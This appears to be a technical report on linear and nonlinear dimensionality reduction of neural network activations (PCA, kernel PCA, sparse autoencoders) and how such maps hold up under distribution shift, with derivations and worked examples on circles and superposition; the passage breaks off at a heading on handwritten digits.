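# Nonlinear dimensionality reduction of neural network representations and its stability under distribution shift

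## Activations, compression and distribution shift

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with short ones while keeping most of the differences between them. Linear methods project the data onto a flat subspace, and the standard one is principal component analysis (PCA). Nonlinear methods can follow curves in the data. Researchers apply both to a neural network's activations, the hundreds or thousands of numbers it computes internally for each input. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but a good compression may show what the network has learned about its inputs.

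Every compression of this kind is fitted to the activations a network produces on a sample of text or images. Later, the network processes other text or images. A map that worked very well on the sample may be useless on the new data, and it can fail in several quite different ways.

### Activations as a data set

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector of numbers from the layer before and produces a new one. The vector a layer produces for an input is called the *activation* at that layer, or the layer's representation of the input.

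Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector of activations for every token at every layer, so researchers must also choose which vectors to keep. They often keep only the one at the last token. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that, in a model that reads from left to right, this vector encodes information about the entire text so far. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) also uses only the last token, which yields one matrix per layer, with a row for each text and a column for each entry of the vector.

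The input to a compression method is such a table, with $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each of length $d$. The architecture fixes $d$. In the model used in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output, is 768 numbers long. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, read activations at three points in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the output of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens; the output of the feedforward block; and the residual stream after both. Each point gives a different data set, so a claim about "the representation" of a text needs to specify the layer and the site.

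### Principal component analysis

The derivation that Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, give for PCA begins with centring. Compute the mean activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every point. Without this step the leading direction may simply point from the origin towards the middle of the data. With the centred points $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \mu$, form the covariance matrix

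$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_i^\top,$$

a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. (Many texts divide by $n$, which rescales the matrix and leaves its directions alone.) For any direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top S u$ measures how widely the data spread along $u$. The aim is to find the $u$ with the greatest spread. Imposing $u^\top u = 1$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

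$$S u = \lambda u,$$

so the answer is an eigenvector of $S$. The spread along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue $\lambda$, which means that the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The next eigenvector has the greatest spread among all directions perpendicular to the leading one, and so on down the list. Keep the top $p$ and make them the columns of a matrix $U$.

The compressed version of $x$ is then $z = U^\top (x - \mu)$, a list of $p$ numbers. The reconstruction $\hat{x} = \mu + Uz$ has as many entries as $x$, and the distance between the two is the reconstruction error, measured here in activation space. Over the whole sample, the squared errors add up to the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. The directions that keep the most variance therefore also minimize the total squared error. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) derives this result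 by starting from the error.

Two details of PCA's algebra matter when the data change. First, centred data from $n$ points vary in at most $n-1$ directions. Five hundred activations of length 768 therefore leave at least 269 directions in which the sample does not vary, and PCA cannot rank these, however important they become later. Second, the formulas for $z$ and $\hat{x}$ use the same $\mu$ for a new activation $x_t$. Ghojogh and Crowley state explicitly that one subtracts the mean of the fitting sample, not that of the new data. If the average activation has moved since fitting, the new batch can land off-centre on the map, and any part of the movement outside the kept directions appears as reconstruction error.

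### Points on a circle

The number of coordinates in an activation vector is a poor guide to how many numbers are needed to locate it among other activations. Suppose that $n$ activations, each with 768 coordinates, are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. PCA finds two directions with nonzero variance, and their eigenvalues are equal. Yet a single number, the angle, specifies any point on the circle. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives these counts separate names. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in the vector, 768. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which is 2 for a circle. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because from any point on the circle one can move only clockwise or anticlockwise.

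One principal component represents the circle poorly. The eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane of the circle captures the same variance. Whichever direction PCA returns, half the variance is lost, and points mirrored across that axis project to the same value. Two components recover the circle perfectly but use two numbers where one, the angle, would be enough. This gap motivates nonlinear methods such as kernel PCA, which runs PCA after an implicit nonlinear mapping of the data. The angle also has a drawback. It jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so close neighbours on either side of the jump get very different values.

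Networks can easily produce bends of this sort. The points (−2, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 3) lie on a straight line. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative entries with zero, moves (−2, 1) to (0, 1). The three points are then no longer on a line, and their embedding dimension rises from 1 to 2.

Schulte and Rügamer define intrinsic dimension locally, by how fast the share of the data inside a ball around a point falls as the ball shrinks. Halving the radius leaves roughly half the share on a curve and about a quarter on a surface. They prove that this dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, provided each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, as nearly all standard layers do. Published estimates nevertheless tend to rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. The usual estimators use the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours,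 and Schulte and Rügamer conclude that they don't track the true value, even in relative terms. This is a reason to doubt any particular figure for a real network, although the concept itself is well defined.

Linear estimates of dimensionality are easier to trust because they are computed directly from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. *Evidence from fMRI* uses both the number of components that together hold 99% of the variance and the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which is exactly 2 for the circle. Neither estimate shows that one number is enough to specify a point on the circle.

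### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on what happens under distribution shift concerns a different method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a vector $f$ of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, while a penalty or a hard cap limits how many entries of $f$ are non-zero. The entries of $f$ are called *latents*, and the corresponding directions form the *dictionary*. Although $f$ is much longer than $x$, it compresses the activation by using few latents for any one input. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders with roughly 16,000 to one million latents, aiming for between 10 and 150 active at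 a time.

PCA describes every input with the same $p$ directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use a different small set of directions for each input. Researchers hope that individual latents then correspond to things a person can name. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists one latent that responds to percent signs after numbers and another that responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

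### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for fitting (in-distribution) and the data encountered later (out-of-distribution). In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its correct answer does not. In the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In *semantic shift*, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term, the later data contains classes that were absent from training.

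Arora, Huang and He (2021) illustrate two kinds of distribution shift in text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Background shift, which is close to covariate shift, occurs when a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable is given book reviews. "Best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie". Semantic shift occurs when a customer asks a flight-booking assistant for meal vouchers, a type of request it has no category for. Arora, Huang and He add that the two shifts often happen together.

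Terms for distribution shift vary between papers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift as a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which *DeepLens* (2023), following an older taxonomy, lists as concept shift. The difference is smaller in practice, because the semantic-shift data in the first paper include handwritten digits shown to a classifier of everyday photographs, and those digits are new classes by any definition.

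A large change in the inputs does not always reduce a model's accuracy. Arora, Huang and He trained a classifier on film reviews that was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses. A detector based on how predictable the text was could distinguish the two sets almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 50 is chance. In contrast, the accuracy of a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% to 67.5% on text from a different source. PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of their relevance to the task, so switching from film reviews to business reviews could change the low-dimensional map considerably without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

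### What "stable" can mean

The weakest requirement for a compressed map is that, once fitted and frozen, it still places new inputs sensibly, meaning that a new point lies close to its own reconstruction and lands near the old points it resembles. Being able to compute coordinates is not enough, because $U^\top(x_t - \mu)$ is defined for any vector of the right length.

A frozen map can reconstruct new data well even when refitting it on that data would find different components. Suppose the new data evenly cover only a quarter of the circle. The frozen two-component map still reconstructs every new point without error, but a fresh PCA finds that a single direction now holds about 96% of the variance, so a user who keeps enough components for 95% will keep one instead of two. The number drops because the sampling has changed, while the curve and the network have stayed the same.

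A frozen map can fail on new data for two reasons. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates them by comparing the subspace that a dictionary mainly covers with the one in which the new activations concentrate. Part of the error would remain even with the best subspace of the same size, because the new activations need more directions. The rest arises because the frozen subspace is misaligned with the new activations, and realigning it can remove only that part.

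In the most demanding sense of stability, a coordinate keeps tracking the same property of the input, and changing it keeps having the same effect on the model's output. Karmacharya and colleagues test the first requirement on images. They label each latent by what the 25 images that activate it most strongly have in common, then check whether the labels fit new images that activate it. The labels fit worse under both kinds of shift. Testing the second requirement takes an intervention, such as deleting the coordinate and observing how the model's output changes. Lim and colleagues' method for realigning a dictionary shows why this second test is necessary. The method leaves the encoder unchanged, so a given input activates the same latents with the same strengths before and after realignment. But they warn that the latents' meanings and causal effects may still change, because both depend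 on the decoder directions, which the method moves.

A successful refit also does not establish what a coordinate means. Suppose favourable film reviews are longer than hostile ones, and a coordinate that seems to track praise actually tracks length. If praise and length are unrelated in book reviews, the frozen map may still place those reviews well and a refit may recover the same direction, but the coordinate will not indicate praise. Conversely, a refit may drop a coordinate that tracks praise in both sets because book reviews vary more in some other respect.

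Stability under distribution shift is separate from stability across training seeds, where the data stay the same and only the random numbers used to start training change. The seed hardly matters for PCA, because the same data give the same eigenvectors up to sign unless eigenvalues tie, as they do on the circle. It matters much more for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. Anyone who refits an autoencoder on new data and finds an old latent missing needs this estimate before attributing the loss to the shift, because the latent might also have gone missing in another run on the old data.

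## The case for linear compression

PCA's reproducibility would be of little use if flat subspaces could not capture the information that networks store. Researchers who rely on linear methods think these subspaces can capture most of it. They appeal to the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space.

### Features as directions

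The formulation that made the hypothesis popular comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They give each feature $i$ a fixed direction $a_i$ and write the activation as a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i s_i a_i,$$

where $s_i$ measures how strongly the input has the feature. In a film review, one direction might stand for praise, and a warmer review would move the activation further along it. The feature itself can be a complicated nonlinear function of the text. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

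The argument for expecting this is efficiency. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying activations by matrices, and a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the current activations. It can therefore detect a feature that lies along a direction in one step. Nonlinear codes may take several layers to read, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that they are generally too inefficient for networks to use. They offer this as an intuition that allows for exceptions.

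The early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". This evidence was weaker than it looked. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, also described in the survey, supports the hypothesis better. They applied linear probes, which predict a feature from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time when predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% of the time when predicting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network's representation of the board had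 looked nonlinear because black and white were the wrong features to probe for.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can give the same reply to almost any counterexample. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. They list several published counterexamples to the strong version, such as circular representations of the days of the week, but such examples don't refute the weak version, however many there are. To make the claim testable, they restrict it to a single feature, model, layer and data set. A feature counts as linearly represented if some linear probe predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance on that data. By this definition, a feature could be linear over film reviews but not over book reviews.

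Few researchers put the hypothesis to such a test. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or *steering*, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's output. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". The existing proofs also cover less than researchers often assume. They concern the last layer, where the model turns its activation into probabilities for the next token, and nobody has yet explained why experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers instead.

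### What a linear map guarantees

The algebra of PCA does not depend on the hypothesis and holds for every activation, including those unlike anything in the fitting sample. Because the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the map $z = U^\top(x-\mu)$ never increases the distance between two activations.

Each coordinate vector $z$ has exactly one reconstruction in the kept subspace, $\hat{x} = \mu + Uz$, which can be computed without a search. Compressing $\hat{x}$ returns exactly $z$, because $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix. An activation that already lies in the subspace is reconstructed unchanged. Adding a vector $v$ to any activation shifts its coordinates by $U^\top v$. These properties do not guarantee that the network would ever produce $\hat{x}$.

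The part that PCA keeps and the part that it loses are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

$$\|x-\mu\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

If a linear map keeps only the first two axes of a centred activation (3, 4, 12), it keeps 25 of the squared length of 169 and loses 144. This split is exact for each point, so a user can calculate how much of a new activation is missed by a map fitted to earlier data. The calculation measures only length, and a short missing piece may still matter a lot to the model's output.

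A linear map also has few parameters, so it is less likely to fit noise in the sample. Specifying a $p$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space takes $p(d-p)$ numbers, which is 7,580 for ten components in 768 dimensions, plus 768 for the mean. A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents on the same activations has about 24.6 million weights. However, having few parameters cannot make up for a sample that lacks the kind of text the network processes later.

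In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) compressed activations of Meta's LLaMa-7B from 4,096 dimensions to 512 before plotting them. This saved memory and time and, by their account, had minimal effect on the results. They also note that a PCA fitted on one set of activations can be applied to another, so that the two sets share a coordinate frame and small differences between experiments become visible. They skip the centring step to keep the origin in place, so the formulas above hold with $\mu = 0$. In both models they studied, the activation at the first position of a text was far longer than the rest. PCA works with squared lengths, so a few such outliers can hide the structure among the other points.

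Because PCA relies on length, the top principal component of a network's activations may reflect the scale in which the network happens to store its numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs. PCA on the transformed embeddings will generally return different components. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that PCA needs a way to measure lengths and angles before it can rank directions, while the linear representation hypothesis doesn't need one. Subtracting the average activation of hostile reviews from that of favourable ones, for example, gives a direction without any such choice.

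### Curved sets in flat subspaces

Curvature alone is not a reason to reject PCA. If a curved set lies in a flat subspace of dimension $p$, as the circle does, then $p$ components reproduce it exactly, and a nonlinear method's only advantage would be using fewer coordinates.

Linear probes can often decode representations even when the points lie on a curve. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Each day is a corner of a seven-sided polygon, so a straight line can separate it from the other six. A linear classifier can therefore identify the day from two principal components, although no single direction puts all seven in order.

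Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the word "linear" should cover cases like this. He writes that the 2022 definition combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and that the second matters more. A representation behaves linearly if its features combine by addition and each grows stronger by scaling. A circle can meet both conditions, but scaling turns it into a flat, two-dimensional disc, because a faint mention of Tuesday lies on the same ray as an emphatic one but nearer the centre. A nonlinear method that kept only the angle would need one fewer coordinate but lose the strength of the mention.

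*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a language model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains. The paper averages the layer 2 activations for each of 150 character counts and runs PCA on the 150 averages. The averages lie along a curve on which only the count varies, and six components capture 95% of their variance. A perfect nonlinear method would therefore reduce the six coordinates to one. Averaging removes the differences between texts with the same count, so individual activations may well lie less close to a curve.

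The other 5% of the variance may not be noise. Olah warns that a model could bend a curve into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values distinguishable. The later components would then carry part of the geometry that separates those values. The number of flat dimensions that real activations occupy has to be measured, and this report covers the evidence on their curvature later.

### More features than dimensions

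The most serious difficulty for PCA, which arises even if every feature is a direction, is that language models seem to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues propose that models do this by *superposition*, in which features have nearly perpendicular directions and so interfere with each other somewhat.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into five numbers and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. Adding a ReLU to the output changed nothing as long as the features were always active. As the features became zero for more of the inputs, the network with the ReLU stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. This works because rarely active features are seldom active at the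 same time, and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference. They say it's very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

Suppose a network represents three features in superposition, using directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the feature strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ vary independently. If all three have equal variance, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not determine a unique leading component. If feature 1 has twice the variance of the others, the leading component is $a_1$, and its coordinate after centring is $s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_3$. The coordinate of the other component is $0.87\,(s_2 - s_3)$, a contrast between two features that may be unrelated. If feature 2 becomes the most variable in new data and the other two have equal variance, the leading component rotates by 60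 degrees, although the feature directions have not changed.

In this example, the two components together lose no information and are only hard to interpret. But when a model has thousands of features in 768 dimensions, there may be no low-dimensional subspace that contains them all. The hypothesis can therefore be true of a model even if PCA compresses its activations badly. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that activations compress more efficiently into a few directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than into principal components.

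*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear probes need more dimensions than a nonlinear decoder to read superposed features. Suppose a model has $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Linear probes can do so from about $k^2\log m$, and no arrangement of the features does much better. For a fixed $k$, the number of storable features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in both cases. But ten times as many active features require roughly a hundred times as many dimensions with linear probes, and only about ten times as many with a nonlinear decoder.

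*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the most recent defence of the hypothesis, accepts that principal components are the wrong directions. It assumes that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at a time. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sparse dictionary too small to hold all the features will recover the ones that are most frequent in its training data. The main condition is that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. Dictionaries fitted on different datasets should then share the features that are frequent in both.

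They tested this prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They fitted sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Between 26% and 59% of the autoencoders' directions matched between collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, for which the median was 1%.

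The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA. Peng and colleagues matched individual components, which can rotate freely within a subspace when their eigenvalues are close, even if the subspace doesn't change. Some pairs of collections also shared data, because one of the five was the full corpus from which the other four were drawn. And even in the best case, about four in ten of the autoencoder's directions had no match. Still, a gap this wide is good evidence that directions chosen for sparsity carry over to new data better than those chosen for variance.

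### Learning the subspaces

A researcher who already suspects what shape a feature takes can use labels instead of PCA to help find the right linear subspace. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave language models sentences about people's birthdays and looked for a linear projection in which the distances between activations matched those between dates on a circle. They found one that also fitted held-out examples. PCA did not readily show the circle, because the activations varied most for reasons other than the date. Adding noise to the subspaces they found impaired the models' reasoning about time, while the same noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. The method can compare only the shapes that the researcher proposes, and several shapes often fit almost equally well.

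Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, find subspaces without using labels. They observe that many features exclude one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "cat". Because such features are never active together, a model can superpose them in one small subspace and keep features that often occur together in perpendicular subspaces. A toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions learned this arrangement when the features were divided into two groups with at most one active feature each.

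To find the subspaces in a real model, Huang and Hahn rotate the activation space and divide the rotated coordinates into blocks. They adjust the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within every block. If a block holds one group of mutually exclusive features, the activations projected onto it fall on a few lines, so neighbours are close. If a block mixes two groups, the points spread out. The procedure begins with many small blocks and merges any two that still share too much information.

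They evaluated the result on GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which other researchers had already traced how particular pieces of information travel. For each of five such pieces, they replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from a different input and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. A good decomposition should concentrate the effect in one block. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean full concentration, their method averaged 0.71, and the best alternative reached 0.56. Principal components cut into blocks of the same sizes scored 0.38 or 0.32, depending on the order in which components were assigned to blocks, and a random rotation scored 0.21.

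## The case for nonlinear compression: kernel PCA and its relatives

Every subspace in Huang and Hahn's decomposition is flat, so it needs extra coordinates wherever the activations curve, as PCA did with the character counts. Supporters of nonlinear methods expect many activations to lie on curved sets. If they are right, a method that follows the curve should describe the activations with fewer coordinates. Those coordinates should also be easier to interpret, because moving along one would change only one property of the input.

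Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) make the case for nonlinear compression in language models in *Curveball Steering*. Steering with one fixed vector moves every activation in a straight line. If the activations lie on a curved surface, moving far enough along that line takes them off the surface, and the later layers receive a vector unlike those the model normally produces. Raval and colleagues blame this for degraded output and unreliable control. They instead use kernel PCA to find curved paths to steer along.

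The claim that nonlinear compression gives fewer coordinates is separate from the claim that it gives more meaningful ones. For kernel PCA, the nonlinear method closest to ordinary PCA, the second claim is easier to defend.

### Deriving kernel PCA

Kernel PCA replaces each activation $x$ with a longer vector $\phi(x)$, whose entries are nonlinear functions of the entries of $x$, and runs PCA on the longer vectors. For an activation with two entries, one choice is

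$$\phi(x) = (x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2).$$

A component is then a weighted sum of squares and products. One such sum is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the squared length of the activation, which no linear component can express.

The mapped vectors can be very large. An activation with 768 entries has 295,296 distinct products of two entries (counting squares) and nearly 76 million products of three. But we can compute inner products of the mapped vectors without constructing the vectors themselves. In the example above, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ equals $(x\cdot y)^2$, which takes about as long to compute as $x\cdot y$. A function that computes these inner products directly from $x$ and $y$ is called a *kernel*, written $k(x,y)$, and the space containing the mapped vectors is called the *kernel space*. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998), in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*,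 showed how to carry out PCA in kernel space using only these inner products.

Write $\tilde\phi(x_i)$ for the mapped point minus the mean of all $n$ mapped points. PCA in kernel space looks for a direction $v$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde\phi(x_i)\,\big(\tilde\phi(x_i)\cdot v\big) = \lambda v.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the mapped points, so if $\lambda$ is nonzero, $v$ must be one too: $v = \sum_j \alpha_j \tilde\phi(x_j)$. We can therefore find $v$ by solving for $n$ weights instead of its millions of entries.

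Let $\tilde K$ be the table of inner products $\tilde K_{ij} = \tilde\phi(x_i)\cdot\tilde\phi(x_j)$. Taking the inner product of the equation above with each mapped point in turn gives $\tilde K^2\alpha = \lambda \tilde K\alpha$, and it is enough to solve

$$\tilde K \alpha = \lambda \alpha.$$

The first equation has other solutions, but they differ only by combinations of mapped points that sum to zero, so they describe the same $v$.

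Nobody has to compute the mean in kernel space. If $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ is the kernel matrix before centring, expanding the inner product of two centred points gives

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m} K_{mj} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m} K_{im} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{m,l} K_{ml}.$$

In other words, subtract from each entry the means of its row and column, then add back the mean of the whole table.

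The direction $v$ must have length one, which requires $\alpha^\top \tilde K\alpha = \lambda\,(\alpha\cdot\alpha) = 1$. Standard software returns an eigenvector $a$ whose own length is one, so $\alpha = a/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The coordinate of the fitting point $x_i$ along $v$ is then

$$v\cdot\tilde\phi(x_i) = (\tilde K\alpha)_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,a_i.$$

Kernel PCA compresses the sample by taking the top $p$ eigenvectors of the centred kernel matrix and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*, derive the same formula differently, by seeking $n$ $p$-dimensional vectors whose inner products match the kernel matrix as closely as possible.

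A case with three points can be checked by hand. Take activations with a single entry each, −1, 0 and 1, and the kernel $(xy+1)^2$. The kernel matrix before and after centring is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 19 & -2 & -17\\ -2 & 4 & -2\\ -17 & -2 & 19\end{pmatrix}.$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ are 4 and 2/3. The coordinates on the leading component are −1.41, 0 and 1.41, which track position along the line. The coordinates on the second are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, which track squared distance from the middle. Kernel PCA produces two coordinates from data that had only one because $x^2$ varies across the sample as well as $x$.

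Kernel PCA fitted on $n$ activations can in general have up to $n-1$ components, regardless of the activations' dimension. PCA's guarantees carry over to kernel space, where the top $p$ components leave the smallest squared error. That error doesn't measure how far a compressed point lies from the original activation, and converting a point in kernel space back into an activation is a separate problem. The coordinates of a new activation are computed from its kernel values with the $n$ fitting points, so the user has to keep those points.

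### What a kernel counts as similar

The main modelling choice in kernel PCA is the kernel, which determines which activations count as similar. A polynomial kernel, $(x\cdot y + c)^q$, is large when two activations are long and point in the same direction. If $c$ is zero and the degree $q$ is even, it is equally large when they point in opposite directions. That would be a bad choice for a model that stores two features in opposite directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes did, because an activation containing one feature would get the same coordinates as an activation containing the other at equal strength. A positive $c$ avoids this by adding lower-degree terms.

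Polynomial kernels also depend on where the origin is, so Raval and colleagues subtract the mean activation before computing the kernel, then centre again in kernel space.

The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

depends only on distance. It equals 1 for identical activations and is close to 0 for any two that are more than a few widths $\sigma$ apart. Both extremes of $\sigma$ are uninformative about curvature. If the width is tiny, the kernel matrix is close to the identity and every component holds the same variance, so there is nothing to compress. If it is huge, the kernel is approximately $1 - \|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring then turns the matrix into the ordinary inner products divided by $\sigma^2$, and the method reduces to linear PCA.

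At moderate widths, the Gaussian kernel picks out local groups. Schölkopf and colleagues applied it to three tight clusters in a plane. The first two components separated the clusters, the next three split the clusters into halves, and the three after that split them again at right angles to the first splits. If each cluster were a topic, the later components would describe position within a topic.

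The cosine kernel divides the inner product of two activations by their lengths. Kernel PCA with this kernel is the same as scaling every activation to length one and then running linear PCA. This scaling solves the problem Ning and colleagues had with the very long activation at the first position of a text. But it discards whatever the length encodes, such as how emphatic a mention is.

Raval and colleagues chose polynomial kernels of degree two or three. They argue that a Gaussian kernel concentrates on local structure, while a polynomial fits the overall shape, and that a low degree keeps the model simple enough to generalise. The argument is plausible, though a low degree simplifies the model only by limiting how sharply the components can bend. The method still fits $n$ weights per component, as it would with any kernel. Schölkopf and colleagues left open which kernel is best for a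 given task.

With any of these kernels, kernel PCA still depends on the units of measurement, as PCA does. Stretching the activations along one direction changes their coordinates, but rotating them all together does not, because rotation preserves inner products and distances.

### The circle with kernels

Kernel PCA on the circle of radius one can be worked out exactly. Points at angles $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have inner product $\cos(\theta-\theta')$. Assume at least five points, evenly spaced. For the kernel without a constant, the double-angle formula gives

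$$(x\cdot y)^2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2(\theta-\theta').$$

Centring removes the constant and leaves exactly two components, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. Opposite points on the circle map to the same point, because angles that differ by 180 degrees give the same direction when doubled. No two of the seven days of the week are opposite, but their order changes, so that Monday lands next to Thursday and Friday instead of Sunday and Tuesday.

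With the constant, the kernel is

$$(x\cdot y+1)^2 = \tfrac32 + 2\cos(\theta-\theta') + \tfrac12\cos 2(\theta-\theta').$$

The eigenvalues divided by $n$ are variances, which equal 1 each for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ and 0.25 each for $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. The first two components therefore account for 2 out of 2.5, or 80% of the variance. Without centring, the leading component would have come from the constant term, with eigenvalue 1.5 and the same value for every point.

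| Kernel | Eigenvalue of cos θ and sin θ | Eigenvalue of cos 2θ and sin 2θ | Variance held by cos θ and sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x\cdot y$ (linear; also cosine) | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| $(x\cdot y)^2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| $(x\cdot y+1)^2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1, many points | 0.21 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25, many points | 0.10 | 0.09 | 22% |

For data on a circle, linear PCA needs two components, the polynomial kernel with a constant produces four, and the Gaussian kernel produces as many as the sample allows. Narrowing the Gaussian spreads the variance over more components. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance therefore depends on the kernel as well as the data.

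None of the kernels returns the angle either, and no other continuous kernel would. Any continuous function that assigns one number to each point of a circle assigns the same number to some pair of opposite points. The difference between the function's values at a point and at its opposite reverses sign after half a turn, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The angle can give every point a different number only because it jumps from 360 degrees to 0.

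Kernel PCA can provide a coordinate for something that linear PCA cannot express. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as an angle and the strength of the mention as distance from the centre, as in Olah's disc, and each day occurs equally often at radius 1 (faint) and radius 2 (emphatic). Every linear component mixes strength with the day. With the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$, one component is the squared distance from the centre, up to scale, so it tracks strength regardless of the day. However, this component ranks third of three, with 21% of the variance, so a user who kept only two components would lose it.

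### Evidence from handwritten digits

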